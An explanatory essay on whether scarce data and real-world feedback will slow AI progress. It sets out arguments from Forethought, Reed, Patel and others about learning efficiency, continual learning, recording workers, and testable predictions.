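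People show that efficient learning is possible. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. The teenager has also spent 16 years watching the world move, though a pretrained model has prior knowledge too. Forethought sees several ways AI could learn more efficiently, including better training methods and artificial data built from a few real examples. It is particularly hopeful about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from material it has just been shown, without any change to its weights.

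Reed doubts that a learning method perfected on code would work on restaurants. Forethought replies that a training method can work in new domains even when a model trained with it does not. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero, the method behind it, mastered both games. The network design that engineers invented for text also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved only for life on the savannah, yet people use it for string theory.

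The distinction is sound, and it answers the simple objection that neural networks generalise badly. But AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself, with exact rules and an unambiguous result every time, and it needed this in Go as much as in chess. The network design for text also needed large collections of images before it could handle them well. These examples show that a method can transfer when the new field supplies data and feedback, but not that it will need little of either. The human example is better evidence for that, though people learn most jobs with a teacher and years of correction.

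Forethought proposes that developers search for learning methods that transfer. They would improve a method on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it masters very different software, such as the game *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting programs and old government computer systems. They would repeat this until a method transferred well, and check it on a few real jobs. Reed objects that nobody can judge a learning method without trying it on varied real problems. His objection is weaker if digital tasks are as varied as Forethought believes, and AI companies have some real work to test on, including their own.

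### What Forethought concedes

Forethought's most important concession is that missing data could significantly delay the first phase, the automation of AI research. Coding examples are plentiful, but few records show good research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. If RL continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of a long and varied job.

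Reed makes the same point in his interview with Transformer. AI research includes running enormous computing clusters and making the chips for them, and much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their job, he thinks a developer would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and such delays would add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments, told the magazine that expert labour is already the limit. He needs specialists to build tasks about attacks on AI systems, and there are only so many of them in the world.

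Patel finds the whole sequence implausible because a system that lacks a child's ability to learn would have to work out how learning should be done. Forethought answers that the first AI systems to do research would make up for poor learning with numbers, speed and knowledge, while people kept doing the parts with little data. A poor learner could in principle design a better learner, just as people who couldn't fly built aircraft. But those people could see whether an aircraft stayed up, and a poor learner would need an equally clear sign that its design was an improvement.

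Forethought expects two further slowdowns once the explosion is under way. First, current models learned today's techniques from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. When AI invents a new technique, no such material exists, so AI has to produce it or learn from less. Second, developers now improve data by paying experts to show what they know. Once AI surpasses the best experts, it has to construct better examples itself by thinking for longer, which uses scarce computing power.

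Forethought gives an example in which, without a data bottleneck, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. A bottleneck that made both steps 50% longer would stretch them to six months and one and a half, so progress would be slower but would still accelerate. If the data problem got worse as AI moved further from what people can check, and the last step also took six months, progress would not accelerate. Forethought argues that the bottleneck should not lengthen one step more than the other, because neither can draw on human experts. It would be surprised if missing data made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

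Forethought is more worried about computing power than about data. Some improvements work only in larger training runs, which a fixed supply of chips rules out. Forethought thinks this could halve its estimate of r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates by itself only if r is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts r below 1 once limited computing power is taken into account. So this acceleration might not happen even if Forethought is right about data.

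### Patel and learning on the job

Patel thinks the missing ingredient is a model that can learn from experience. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending over a hundred hours on small AI tools for his show. The models did a passable job of tidying transcripts and picking out clips, but they didn't improve as an employee would, and users could only rewrite the instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing written notes to the next one.

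Patel calls the missing ability continual learning. To explain why it matters, he gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told the biologist that image classification was a textbook problem. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and no one would build a separate training programme for every small task in every laboratory. Patel thinks most jobs require a hundred such judgements a day.

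If models could learn this way, Patel expects wide deployment to cause rapid progress. Copies of one model would do different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned, so a single system would in effect be learning every job at once. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could happen without further improvement in algorithms. But he expects the ability to arrive in stages, with rivals imitating each one, and he expects each additional copy of a model to teach it less.

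Like Reed, Patel expects AI to learn at work, and like Forethought, he thinks a good enough learner would solve much of the data problem. He points out that people with little training can steer today's robots through useful jobs, so a learner as good as a person would not need most of the household recordings that robot companies collect. Kapoor and Narayanan think firms use AI less than they might because organisations take time to change. Patel disagrees, because firms hire strangers all the time and he thinks they would hire AI at once if it could do what a new employee does.

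Several people replied that existing methods could go further than Patel thinks. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, suggested that people at work mostly notice whether something went well and adjust, which resembles RL. Models are worse than people at learning from one example and at judging their own work in a way that stays reliable when they are trained on those judgements. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree, and both are improving. But AI judges tend to accept poor work from other AI systems, which suggests that models' ability to judge their own work still needs to improve.

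Dwarkesh Patel used the example of an AI that does a small firm's taxes to argue that a model must work for hours before anyone can see whether it succeeded. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that developers can split the job into small steps, such as finding a receipt or filling in a box, and check each one. This would help a great deal with training, but the steps have to be very reliable. If a tax return takes 200 steps and a model gets each right 99% of the time, it completes only 13% of returns without a mistake. At 99.9%, it completes 82%. Some judgements, such as whether a dinner was a business expense, may go unchecked until an audit.

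### Recording a million people

Forethought estimates that if everyone cooperated, 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras, giving AI 300 years of experience of that job within four months (4,000 months is 333 years). Covering all 1,016 occupations in the US government's O\*NET database would take about a million people, or roughly one American worker in 160. At a hypothetical fee of $10,000 each, the total would be about $10 billion. AI companies already spend billions a year on outside data, according to Transformer, so the largest could afford it.

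Whether 333 years of recordings is enough depends on how efficiently the model learns. If a person takes five years to become a good claims handler, a model that learned as efficiently as a person would have 67 times what it needed. But by Forethought's own figures, today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. At the low end of that range, a model would need 500,000 years of recordings, or 1,500 times what there is.

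That overstates the shortage, because most of those tokens teach language and general knowledge, which the model would already have. T-Tech's support model needed only 4,270 conversations for its narrow job. Cotra imagined that millions of rounds of video game practice might cut the number of real examples a model needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000, a similar reduction. Reed, however, guesses that coding alone would have taken tens of billions of hours, while all the recordings together would come to less than 700 million.

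Even an excellent learner would lack some of the information it needed, because many outcomes come later than four months. If customers who reopen insurance claims do so evenly over the six months after payment, the recordings would include only about a third of the reopenings, because the average claim would have two months of follow-up. The insurer could supply the rest by waiting another six months. The delay is a bigger problem for managers' decisions. If each manager reorganises a team once in five years, 1,000 of them would carry out about 67 reorganisations during the recording, and nobody would know by the end how any of them had worked out.

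The data would also contain few rare cases. If each handler settles 600 claims a year, 1,000 handlers would settle 200,000 in four months. A problem that occurs once in 100,000 claims would appear twice on average, and there is about a one in seven chance that it would not appear at all. A problem that occurs once in a million claims would probably be absent. The season matters too, since filming accountants from May to August would capture little of the rush before the April tax deadline.

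Forethought itself identifies firm-specific knowledge as the gap. A thousand technicians could show a model how their laboratories prepare slides, and the next laboratory might still do it differently. Forethought expects AI to shadow the person who does the job, as an apprentice would. Patel considers this kind of on-the-job learning unsolved. If it worked, every firm could do it at the same time, so it might add months rather than decades to the whole process.

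In Patel's version of the estimate, a million copies of a model working for four months would gain as much experience as the million people on camera, with the advantage that the records would contain the model's own mistakes and some of their consequences. The copies could also keep working until the late results came in. But customers would have to put up with the mistakes, and someone would have to trust the model with a job it had not yet learned.

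The estimate is therefore most reliable for common tasks with quick results, where a million recordings would probably fill most gaps in coverage for a learner that learns as well as a person. It also assumes that firms allow the recording, but many refuse to share even ordinary files.

### Gains in different fields

Mathematics is the best evidence that models can improve without deployment. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and developers have since turned to research problems. Developers did not need customers to use the proofs, because a program can check a final answer or a formal proof. They can have AI generate many problems, keep those whose answers check out, and train on them. However, this kind of progress depends on answers being easy to check, and both sides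 agree that they are in mathematics.

Coding has also improved quickly, but the main cause is unclear. It could be the vast public record programmers have left, the instant feedback from tests, the millions of people using coding agents, or the enormous effort AI companies have put into them. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out that the single prompt behind it ran to many thousands of lines, that students often write simple operating systems as coursework, and that Google had not checked whether its agents copied public code. Although they expect slow change, they still counted the result as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks without getting stuck. However, there were plenty of examples of this kind of task to learn from.

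AI companies also use their own systems. Reed accepts this as an exception to his argument, and extends the exception to some marketing, communications and legal work. Forethought gives it more weight, because when a model is weak at some part of AI research, the company can watch it fail, ask its own researchers what went wrong, and build training tasks to match. This may partly explain why Claude Code has improved at the work of Anthropic's own staff. If AI research is the most important job to automate, the companies already have the deployment they need for it. Reed could reply that this supports his theory, since they are improving so fast at this job because they practise it every day.

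Progress on office work is evidence against the strongest form of Reed's view. The best score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, has risen steeply since the test launched. Most businesses that do such work don't let AI companies train on it, so purchased demonstrations, practice environments and general improvement must account for much of the gain. But Reed warns that scores on tests like this can rise faster than practical results, and in mid-2026 the best system still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

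Nobody has measured progress in management, care work and much of medicine well enough to tell whether scarce feedback has slowed it. The lack of measured gains is weak evidence that models have not improved in these fields, but it supports Reed's point about testing, since a developer that wanted to improve them would have few tests to measure its progress against.

The evidence suggests that scarce feedback has made AI progress uneven but has not stopped it. Models can apparently learn without customers when a program can check their answers. When experts can judge a finished product, developers can pay them for much of the feedback that deployment would otherwise provide. Neither finding is strong evidence about work whose results depend on other people's reactions or take years to appear, and no one has yet shown a model learning such work in a laboratory. Forethought's central claim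 also remains untested, because it concerns learning methods that do not exist yet.

### What each side expects next

The disagreement is mostly about future systems, so the predictions are more useful than the past record. The table shows what should happen if deployment is essential, as Reed thinks, and what should happen if better learning methods are enough, as Forethought thinks.

| What to watch | If deployment is essential | If better learning methods are enough |
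|---|---|---|
| A method developed on code and mathematics, tried on unfamiliar specialist software | It needs large amounts of new data | It learns the software from a few examples |
| Fields where firms use little AI | They fall further behind coding | They catch up soon after AI research speeds up |
| Scores on tests compared with results for customers | Scores rise much faster | Results follow soon after scores |
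| The year after AI automates AI research | Abilities stay as uneven as before | AI learns most work in competitive industries |

Narayanan has said he would change his mind if a developer created a real-world ability mostly in a laboratory, such as planning a wedding, or talking to a client and drafting an effective legal complaint. The ability would count even if the system were too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He would also take notice of a general assistant that could reliably send emails and book flights without special preparation. Cotra worries that companies may not bother to build such an assistant until after AI has transformed their research, in which case the public would get little warning.

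An experiment on past progress could help sooner. Reed attributes most of the improvement in what models achieve with a given amount of computing to better data, and Forethought thinks it plausible that better data explains a large part. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating the role of data. A developer could, for example, train models with every combination of old and new data and old and new methods, and measure how much computing each needs to reach the same score. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old data and old methods need 100 units. If new data alone cuts this to 20 and new methods alone cut it to 50, better data has contributed more, and automated researchers would have to keep finding or making better data to continue the trend. If the results were reversed, Forethought's forecast would be better supported.

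The two sides' forecasts differ by years. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Patel said in June 2025 that he would bet at even odds on AI doing a small firm's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on AI learning any office job as easily as a person by 2032. In December he put human-level learning on the job another five to ten years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave even odds of such learning by the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to compress years of progress into months. He imagined companies achieving it by retraining their models on fresh data from real work every week, and eventually every day. Cursor already retrains more often than that, but it does so for only one product, in the field with the fastest feedback.
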